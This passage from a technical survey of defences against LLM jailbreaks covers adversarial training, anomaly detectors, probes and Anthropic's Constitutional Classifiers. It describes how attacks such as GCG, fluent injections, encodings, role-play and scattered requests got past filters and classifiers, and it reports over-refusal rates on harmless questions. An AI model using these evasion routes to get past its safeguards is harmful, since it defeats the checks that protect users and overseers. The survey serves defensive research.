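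The tests of ReFAT used 400 requests and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. On Mistral 7B, ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6% and PAIR's from 69.7% to 21.8%, both lower than with CAT. On Llama 3 8B, CAT and LAT did slightly better against GCG, while ReFAT did better against PAIR. ReFAT had its clearest lead when the attacker removed the refusal feature directly, but ReFAT trains on this attack, which requires access to the model's internals.

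The method assumes that removing r is close to the worst thing an attacker can do. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing r with 99 random directions, and found that removing r did nearly the most damage when it was taken from the last few layers. This is a fairly weak test, since a gradient search could find directions much more damaging than random ones. Some GCG attacks still succeeded by leading the model to answer in Italian or very colloquial English. The requests used to calculate r contained little of either, and the researchers suggest using more varied ones.

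### Circuit breakers

The methods so far train a model to refuse while something interferes with its processing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which instead change what happens once a model has started on a harmful answer. The training data include examples of harmful answers, and training aims to make the activations that produce such answers unusable, whatever prompt led to them. The method does not search for a worst case or construct any attack.

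The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model in training. The loss is

a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + b · ‖k − k₀‖

where h and h₀ are the new and original activations on harmful text, and k and k₀ are those on text the model should still handle normally. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns an activation of (1, 0), say, towards (0, 1), and the max stops it from turning any further. The other term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The weight a falls by half during training while b rises from zero to meet it, so the training concentrates first on disrupting harmful answers and later on preserving everything else.

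Llama 3 refuses harmful requests, so it seldom reaches the activations that need changing. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some examples and left only the harmful answers, so that the model would process them without refusing first. They also added examples of correct refusals to the ordinary text, so that the model would keep its original refusal training as a first barrier.

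Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B fulfilled from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test conditions, including plain requests. With prefilling, the share fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, since a model with circuit breakers can stop even after a harmful opening. Mistral 7B with circuit breakers averaged 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for the R2D2 model, though R2D2 was still better against GCG, the attack used in its training. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed.

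Protection depended on which subjects the training examples covered. When Zou and colleagues trained a model on one category of harm at a time, it resisted requests in that category well and those in distant categories less well. The method also relies on the answers themselves being harmful, so it offers little protection against prompt injections like the one hidden in the CV.

Zou and colleagues' most impressive claim was that circuit breakers withstood attacks on the embeddings, which succeeded on only 9.6% of requests against Llama 3. Within weeks, Schwinn, who had worked on CAT, raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. Schwinn concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that Zou and colleagues might have overestimated the method's robustness. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers with adaptive text attacks.

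### Whether resistance carries over to text

A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, because the embedding table holds only one embedding for each token. If ε is smaller than the distance from a token's embedding to its nearest neighbour, no other token is within the limit, so every attack in training is an input that nobody could type. Similarly, a perturbed activation may be one that no prompt produces.

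Training on perturbed embeddings that no typed text could produce can still help a model resist attacks that users can type. *MixAT* compares versions of Llama 3 8B, none of which had trained on GCG. GCG succeeded on 52.5% of requests against a model trained only on paraphrased attacks, and on 7.5% against one trained with CAT, which perturbs embeddings. Paraphrased attacks succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the first model and 30% against the second. CAT thus protected well against GCG's odd strings of tokens but less well against fluent rewording.

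Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical reason why there is any protection. They study a simplified transformer that reads N numerical examples and predicts the next value. An attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each, while training perturbs their embeddings by up to ε. They prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

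(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ measure how much the embedding table stretches its inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them. If these stay fixed, a larger ε lowers the limit on the error, even though the attacker changes inputs and the training changes embeddings. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the constant remains however large ε is. The simplified model also has no words to reword, so the proof does not explain why paraphrases get through.

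A simpler explanation is that those paraphrases lie far outside the region that CAT covers. CAT moves each token's embedding a short distance, while translating a request or changing its tense replaces many of the tokens and often changes how many there are. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) distinguishes between finding the worst input near each training prompt, which CAT does well, and having training prompts that cover what people actually write, which CAT does not address.

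Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack called inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to generate prompts that could naturally have come before a given harmful answer. They also used such prompts for a defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT). They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective and applied CAT to those. *MixAT* takes a similar approach, perturbing the embeddings of a paraphrased request half the time and of the original the other half. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and "any" is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

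| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| *MixAT*, with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

All the earlier methods stopped most GCG attacks but failed against natural prompts. Hu and colleagues removed the size limit from CAT and restricted only the number of steps, so a small ε did not cause the failure. The comparison favours DAT, because it trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the inpainting attack. But both the prompts and the perturbations mattered. Without the perturbations, inpainting succeeded on 23% of requests and best-of-N on 88%.

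### The effect on harmless requests

The usual test for false refusals here is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the *MixAT* tests, undefended Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them, the CAT version 48.4% and the *MixAT* version 40%. At least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of harmful requests against the CAT version and 25% against the *MixAT* version, so the *MixAT* version was much safer than the CAT version, but it refused most of the harmless questions. Larger models did no better. Qwen2.5 32B answered 98.8% of the XSTest questions before *MixAT* training and 47.2% after.

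Other papers report very different figures for the same methods. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B still answered 96.6% of XSTest questions after CAT and 97.6% after ReFAT, but they had put 150 other XSTest questions into their training data. Hu and colleagues measured only 66% for the undefended model, 46.4% after either CAT or DAT, and 67.2% with circuit breakers, though Zou and colleagues had trained the circuit breakers on XSTest too. Because the starting points differ so much, the figures are only comparable within each paper. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, circuit breakers raised Llama 3's false refusals from 2.2% to 6.2%.

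*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly removes the refusal direction during training, much as ReFAT does. In the paper's own comparison on Llama 3 8B, false refusal rates were 16.5% for circuit breakers, 28.5% for LAT, 29% for the new method and 39.5% for plain refusal training. Perturbing the model's internals therefore does not necessarily cause more false refusals than plain refusal training.

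Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. Fu and Wang had a judge compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral 7B won 91% of comparisons before CAT and 16% after it. Fu and Wang tried to reduce the damage by adding a penalty that keeps the σᵢ in their formula close together. The penalty raised Vicuna 7B's win rate from 37% to 65%, though slightly more attacks succeeded. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 46% to 30% and hardly changed its resistance to attacks.

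Developers can adjust the balance between resistance and usefulness after training. *MixAT* scaled the learned weight changes up or down and found that between half and full strength kept most of the resistance with little loss of usefulness, while more than full strength led to many false refusals. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) argues that LAT's perturbations produce too narrow a range of harmful behaviour because each one targets a fixed answer. It removes these targets and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals on borderline questions.

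## Detecting attacks as anomalies

Adversarial training can only use attacks that a person or a search has already produced. For anomaly detection, the developer instead starts by collecting prompts like those users normally send and building a statistical description of them.

An anomaly detector computes a score s(x) that measures how far an input x is from normal, and flags x if the score exceeds a threshold T. To set T without any attacks, a developer can score a fresh sample of ordinary prompts and choose the value that 99% of the scores fall below. About 1% of ordinary prompts will then cause false alarms, as long as future prompts resemble the sample. But the developer needs attacks to measure the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Lowering T raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If the service blocks everything the detector flags,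 every false alarm is also a false refusal.

A safety classifier may miss an attack that resembles none of its labelled examples. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, point out that harmful examples are scarce, sensitive and quickly out of date. They used AUC to compare detectors of jailbreaks that combine images and text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. Two versions of LlavaGuard, which learns from labelled harmful examples, had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.38.

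An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of an attack to detect it, so it could in principle catch attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This only works if the attack looks abnormal on the score the developer chose.

### Perplexity filters

One simple score is how badly a language model predicts the prompt. For a prompt x of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

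where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English is fairly predictable, while the strings that GCG produces are mostly gibberish and have very high perplexity.

Suppose a prompt has eight ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, followed by an attack string of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.001. The average of −log p is (8 × 1.386 + 8 × 6.908) / 16, or about 4.15, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 63. The first half alone has a perplexity of 4, and the second half 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass this prompt if it scored the whole text, but flag it if it scored eight tokens at a time. An attacker can lower the overall perplexity further by adding ordinary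 text. With 24 ordinary tokens before the same attack string, it falls to about 16, but a sliding window of eight tokens still reaches 1,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates individual tokens, taking their context into account.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, all long since superseded. One filter scored the whole prompt and the other scored chunks of ten tokens. They set each filter's threshold at the highest score it gave to any request in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, without GCG's additions. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of the GCG attacks on every model, and the chunk filter caught all of them. However, on ordinary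 instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of prompts on average, and the chunk filter wrongly flagged 8.9% on average and 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping that many harmless prompts untenable.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. The best single threshold was 997, and nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts also raised false alarms, scoring ten times as high as the attacks. These tended to be very short or to contain computer code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Short prompts can score high because, in a three-word prompt, one rare word makes up a large part of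 the average.

GCG prompts are long and have high perplexity, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both features. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, with few false alarms, but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. The improvement also depended on labelled attacks, which a pure anomaly detector does not use.

The handwritten jailbreaks got through because they are fluent. A jailbreak written as a story or role-play consists of ordinary sentences, so a language model predicts each word about as well as in any other story. Perplexity depends on how likely the wording is, and the text's purpose affects it only indirectly.

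Attackers can also make automated attacks more fluent. Researchers had broken the detectors proposed for altered images, even without knowing the detectors' weights, so Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to GCG's objective. With a small weight on this goal, almost all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 20% passed the chunk filter, but the attack worked hardly better than asking the harmful question directly. Shortening the attack string from 20 tokens to 10 raised average attack success from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the chunk filter from 17% to 32%. On this evidence, evading a perplexity filter looked difficult in 2023.

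Attackers no longer need GCG for this, because they can have another language model write the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's tests of a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0. An injected instruction in an email or calendar entry tried to make the model send the attacker private information from the user's conversation. TAP's best injection succeeded in 99.8% of test conversations despite the filter, which it was not designed to evade. The best injection from another method, in which one model proposes injections and a second criticises them, succeeded in 65.4%. In one of Google's email tests with no defence, the two methods reached 99.8% and 66.2%.

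### Distance in embedding space

A detector that scores meaning instead of wording might do better on fluent attacks. Embedding models that work on whole texts turn each prompt into a single list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings end up close together. The developer can then measure how far a new prompt is from normal ones. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

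where x is now the embedding of the new prompt, μ is the average embedding of normal prompts and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. If normal prompts have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a prompt that lies 10 units from the average in the first direction is unremarkable (d = 1), while one that lies 5 units away in the second is far from normal (d = 5). Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, tried to separate 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance from the average gave an AUC of 0.73, and the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.94.

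Their own method, T3, allows normal prompts to form several clusters. It uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three collections of instructions and conversations. It draws a ball around each safe prompt's embedding, just large enough to contain a fixed number of that prompt's nearest neighbours. A new prompt inside many of these balls is in a crowded region, while one inside none is unlike any of the safe prompts. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt and checks which safe prompts fall inside it. These comparisons give four measurements for each of three embedding models. A further model, fitted only to the measurements of safe prompts, turns the twelve numbers into one anomaly score.

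Ganguly and colleagues report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts in each benchmark. The version of T3 that draws a boundary around safe examples had a rate of 2.0% to 4.1% on three collections of hate speech and offensive language. Its rate was much higher on lists of harmful requests: 17.3% on AdvBench, 45.4% on JailbreakBench, 58.5% on HarmBench and 68.0% on MaliciousInstruct. PolyGuard, a supervised safety classifier, had higher rates than T3 on all four of these lists.

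The good results on hate speech may partly reflect where the texts came from. The three hate speech collections consist of social media posts, while the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate the two by recognising posts, without detecting hate at all. Harmful requests have the same form as harmless ones, so a detector can distinguish them only by subject matter.

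T3 might also perform worse in practice than in these tests. It can be trained without examples of attacks, but finding the threshold that catches 95% of attacks requires them. Two of the four measures, as Ganguly and colleagues define them, depend on the other prompts in the batch being tested. In the benchmarks an attack has many similar attacks around it, but in real traffic it might be alone among thousands of ordinary prompts. Speed is less of a problem, since checking the output every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% on a workload of 500 prompts and 6% on one of 5,000.

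Detection depends heavily on the safe examples. When Ganguly and colleagues used a dataset whose "safe" half contained a lot of profanity, T3 and every other method they tested did no better than chance. With cleaner examples, T3 caught 95% of attacks from HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as a student's innocent questions, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. T3 did far better on HILL than on most lists of undisguised harmful requests, so it may be responding to HILL's distinctive phrasing.

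### Confidence in the first token

A detector can also look at how the chat model responds. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measure the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. They argue that a jailbreak confuses the model, for example by setting its safety training against the user's instructions, and so lowers this confidence. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), adds little time because the model calculates token probabilities anyway. A set of harmless prompts took 396 seconds to process with FJD and 394 seconds without it.

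FJD first puts a short instruction, such as a reminder to be a good assistant, in front of the prompt. This tends to raise the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. The score is then

c = max over v of exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_w / τ)

where z_v is the model's raw score for token v, the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and τ is a temperature that evens out the probabilities when it rises. FJD flags the prompt if c is below the threshold. The temperature matters because it can change which of two prompts looks more confident. Take a vocabulary of three tokens. Raw scores of (10, 9, 1) give a confidence of 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.62 at τ = 2, while (10, 8, 8) gives 0.79 and then 0.58. The researchers chose τ on a training set that included jailbreaks, so FJD does need some examples of attacks.

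They tested it on jailbreaks built from AdvBench requests and an equal number of harmless prompts from three other datasets. The table gives AUCs for two of the models. Cipher is an attack that conducts the conversation in encoded text.

| Model and attack | Perplexity | FJD without the added instruction | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
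| Llama 2 7B, Cipher | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 7B, Cipher | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

An AUC near 0 means that the score almost always rates harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, which makes them more predictable than ordinary prompts. At the threshold used for Llama 2 7B, the perplexity filter flagged 97% of harmless prompts and 0.4% of the Cipher attacks. Confidence was also reversed on Vicuna, where the model's confidence in its first token was higher on GCG and AutoDAN prompts than on harmless ones. Both attacks search for prompts that make a chosen opening more likely, which may explain this. On Llama 2, the same attacks lowered confidence. A developer who flags only low confidence would therefore miss these attacks on Vicuna.

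FJD detected 93.3% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2 7B, with a false alarm rate of 12.9%, and 67.7% on Vicuna 7B, with a false alarm rate of 22.6%. Both models were already old when the paper appeared. On the somewhat newer Llama 3 8B and on ChatGPT 3.5, FJD's AUC was between 0.88 and 0.96 against attacks developed on other models.

FJD failed, with an AUC of 0.48, against an attacker with white-box access who optimised a GCG string against both Vicuna and the detector. Strings optimised against FJD on other models transferred badly, and FJD still separated them from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. Chen, Xia and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, which is more practical for a company with a closed model than for one that releases its weights.

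### Traces in activations

The first token reflects only the end result of processing the prompt. The model's activations contain much more information, including differences that may never show in the answer. A pure anomaly detector could record the activations that ordinary prompts produce and measure how far a new prompt's activations are from them, as with embeddings. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) also looks for unusual patterns in activations, but it uses labelled jailbreaks to find them.

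At each layer, they stack the activations for all the prompts into a three-dimensional array X, whose dimensions are the prompt, the position of the token and the individual activation. They then approximate it as

X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1 to 20

Each of the 20 terms is a pattern formed by multiplying three lists together, written with the symbol ∘. The list cᵣ describes which activations the pattern involves, bᵣ where in the text it occurs, and aᵣ how strongly it appears in each prompt. Each prompt is therefore reduced to 20 numbers per layer, one for each pattern. A simple classifier, trained on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak. Across eight models, the two kinds of prompt became easy to separate within the first few layers.

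Kadali and Papalexakis used the score to interfere with the answer, skipping any layer where the probability exceeded 0.7. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal training removed, so that any resistance would come from their method. In their test, 78 of 100 jailbreaks failed, and 6 of 100 harmless prompts produced a disrupted answer. A jailbreak counted as having failed if the answer was harmless or incoherent, so these figures are not detection and false alarm rates. Most of the 22 successful jailbreaks were role-plays that kept repeating their instructions.

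This was also a fairly easy test of whether the method generalises, because the training and test jailbreaks came from the same larger collection and neither set included attacks optimised by GCG or PAIR. The result shows that familiar handwritten jailbreaks can be recognised from activations, but it gives little information about unfamiliar ones.

### Testing on strategies withheld from training

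The case for anomaly detection rests partly on the assumption that classifiers trained on known attacks will miss new ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* by removing one jailbreak strategy at a time from their classifier's training data. The classifier was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When all strategies were in the training data, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks, and its overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

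They then trained it five more times, each time leaving out every jailbreak of one type and testing on that type:

| Withheld strategy | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Claiming that the model is a superior one | 100% |
| Claiming a special mode with full access | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
| Giving an ethical reason to break the rules | 92% |

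The detector did much better on unseen strategies than the assumption would suggest. But the first three strategies in the table belong to one family, so when one was held out, the training data still contained two similar ones. The ethical appeal was the least like the others, and the detector missed 8% of those prompts, compared with 1.7% in the test on known strategies. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks using more distinct strategies are more likely to escape detection.

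Mislabelling probably left some examples of the withheld strategy in the training data. People had labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by type, including ten ethical appeals, and a classifier with an accuracy of a little over 80% labelled the rest. The jailbreaks also often mentioned OpenAI, guidelines and ethics, so a detector could learn those words from any of the strategies. The researchers used only English prompts and excluded random-looking strings, so the test does not cover attacks that differ from known ones in language or form.

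### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. It will flag 950 attacks and about 100,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

In general, if attacks make up a share q of prompts, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are real attacks is

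q d / ( q d + (1 − q) f )

In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, like the one for FJD, q is 0.5 and 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In the example, q is 0.0001 and 0.9% of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless prompt in 10,500.

The detectors described here are far from that on most tests. T3's lowest false alarm rate on the hate speech collections, 2.0%, would produce about 200,000 false alarms in the example. Its rate on JailbreakBench, 45.4%, would produce about 4.5 million. At that rate, a service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse almost half of its harmless users' requests.

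A service can instead send flagged prompts to a slower and more accurate check. If the second check also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, about 900 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts remain flagged. The second check only has to examine about 1% of the traffic, and the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces computation in the same way. This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusual wording, they will wrongly flag many of the same harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues also found perplexity more promising for selecting prompts for further treatment, or for helping to identify malicious users, than for blocking prompts.

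Counting flags per user can help because attackers often need many attempts. If the false alarm rate is 1% and false alarms are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts has only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags. Someone who sends 20 attacks would almost certainly get at least three. But false alarms are not independent for a person who regularly writes in code or in a language that the detector's developer left out of the normal examples. That person could be flagged on most prompts without doing anything wrong.

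### Why unusual is not the same as harmful

These scores all measure how much an input differs from a reference sample, but the developer wants to know whether the input is harmful. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but only raises the perplexity to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" preserves the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045, which is above the best threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found for detecting attacks.

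Many harmful prompts are normal in form. Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that every harmful request in AdvBench would pass, because the filter was meant to catch the attack strings added to such requests. The chat model therefore had to refuse the plain requests itself. Prompt injections can look even more ordinary, like the hidden line in the job candidate's CV.

Changing the reference sample changes what counts as unusual, but not always in a way that helps detect attacks. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly every method could separate mathematics problems from questions about philosophy or cooking when the reference sample was mathematics. That would help keep a mathematics tutor on topic. But a general chat service has to accept all three subjects, and a harmful chemistry question may be much closer to a harmless one than either is to a recipe.

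*SelfGuard* tries to teach the detector which departures matter, still without using real attacks. Jing and colleagues alter harmless image-text pairs by mismatching the image and text, inserting a harmful concept from a list based on safety policies, or adding a template like those used in jailbreaks to disguise a request. The detector learns to give high scores to these altered pairs and low scores to harmless changes such as paraphrases and cropped images. This makes the score a closer measure of harmfulness, but the developer has to guess in advance what kinds of departure attackers will use, which loses part of the advantage of anomaly detection.

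Unusual messages and forbidden messages overlap most in a service with a narrow purpose. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service on which medical students practise interviewing simulated patients. It defines a jailbreak as any attempt to steer the conversation towards unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour, so a question that would be harmless elsewhere can be a violation. The detector learns from labelled conversations and scores each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. On 281 messages from conversations it had not trained on, the most accurate version caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other messages. About a quarter of its flags were therefore false, even in this favourable setting,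 where more than a fifth of messages were jailbreaks.

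## Safety classifiers and probes around the model

Most detectors in commercial chat services learn from labelled examples of harm, as the clinical detector did, because forbidden and permitted requests can be very similar. Anthropic gives the example that its rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. From the labels, a classifier learns which small differences matter and which large ones, such as an unusual language, don't.

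The drawback is that a classifier may learn to recognise harm only in the forms that its examples take. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token t a score

z_t = w · h_t + b

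where h_t is the activation at that token, and the weights w and b come from training on labelled prompts. The training set contained short prompts and conversations of several turns, but no very long prompts or jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed. "Stories" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a narrative.

| Detector | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Stories |
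|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

All four wrongly flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts, but between 7% and 14% of harmless questions about security.

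The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 and the other 9,950 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is about −0.98, and the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The short-window version averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which would be 4 here. This fixed the failure on long prompts without any long training examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The short windows made almost no difference on stories, where the harm was in an unfamiliar form.

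### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to close this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers* by generating labelled examples in many forms. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For example, one rule might forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, while another permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories are meant to limit false refusals.

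A language model without safety training then wrote requests covering every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Other steps produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, changing the system prompt, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often in combination. A model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The team then added a large pool of harmless text. When the threat changes, a developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

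The team fine-tuned two language models on these data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to a filter. The output classifier reads the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it at any token. Its labels say only whether the complete answer is harmful, so it has to predict this from the part written so far. During training, its prediction at token t is

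p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)

where z_t is its raw score at that token, σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. Suppose that σ(z) is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 at three successive tokens. At first these are also the predictions, but by the end of training the third prediction is 0.8. This matches how a service uses the classifier, since it can't take back a decision to stop an answer.

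### Paying people to break the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated judge scored each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model typically gave, and the answer counted if it earned at least half the usual score.

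About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful person answered six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring reports scored well by exploiting weaknesses in the judge, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

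Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. This is the version that cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The test included 5,681 attempts built with techniques and text changes that the team had kept out of the training augmentation, so the result is evidence that the classifiers can handle a familiar subject when it is disguised in unfamiliar ways. The result may slightly overstate their performance, because the team also used its collection of jailbreaks to choose the thresholds.

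The practical version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to find, within a week, one jailbreak that would make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The successful methods included encodings, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

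The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated judge on whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining their attacks against them.

### Judging an answer in its conversation

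Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. The input classifier may not flag the separate pieces. Other attacks in the paper make the model answer in disguised language, which the output classifier may not detect without the prompt that explains the disguise.

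These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive a worse answer. The difference between the scores under the two attacks suggests that other disguises might reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic's team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made it harder for attackers to find attacks that worked, but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, the team built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one.

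In this two-stage system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic reaches the large one. The system therefore uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so further reductions had to come mainly from the first stage.

### Linear probes as the first stage

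The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage because the chat model has already computed the activations it reads. The paper estimates that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

The probe estimates the probability of harm at token t as

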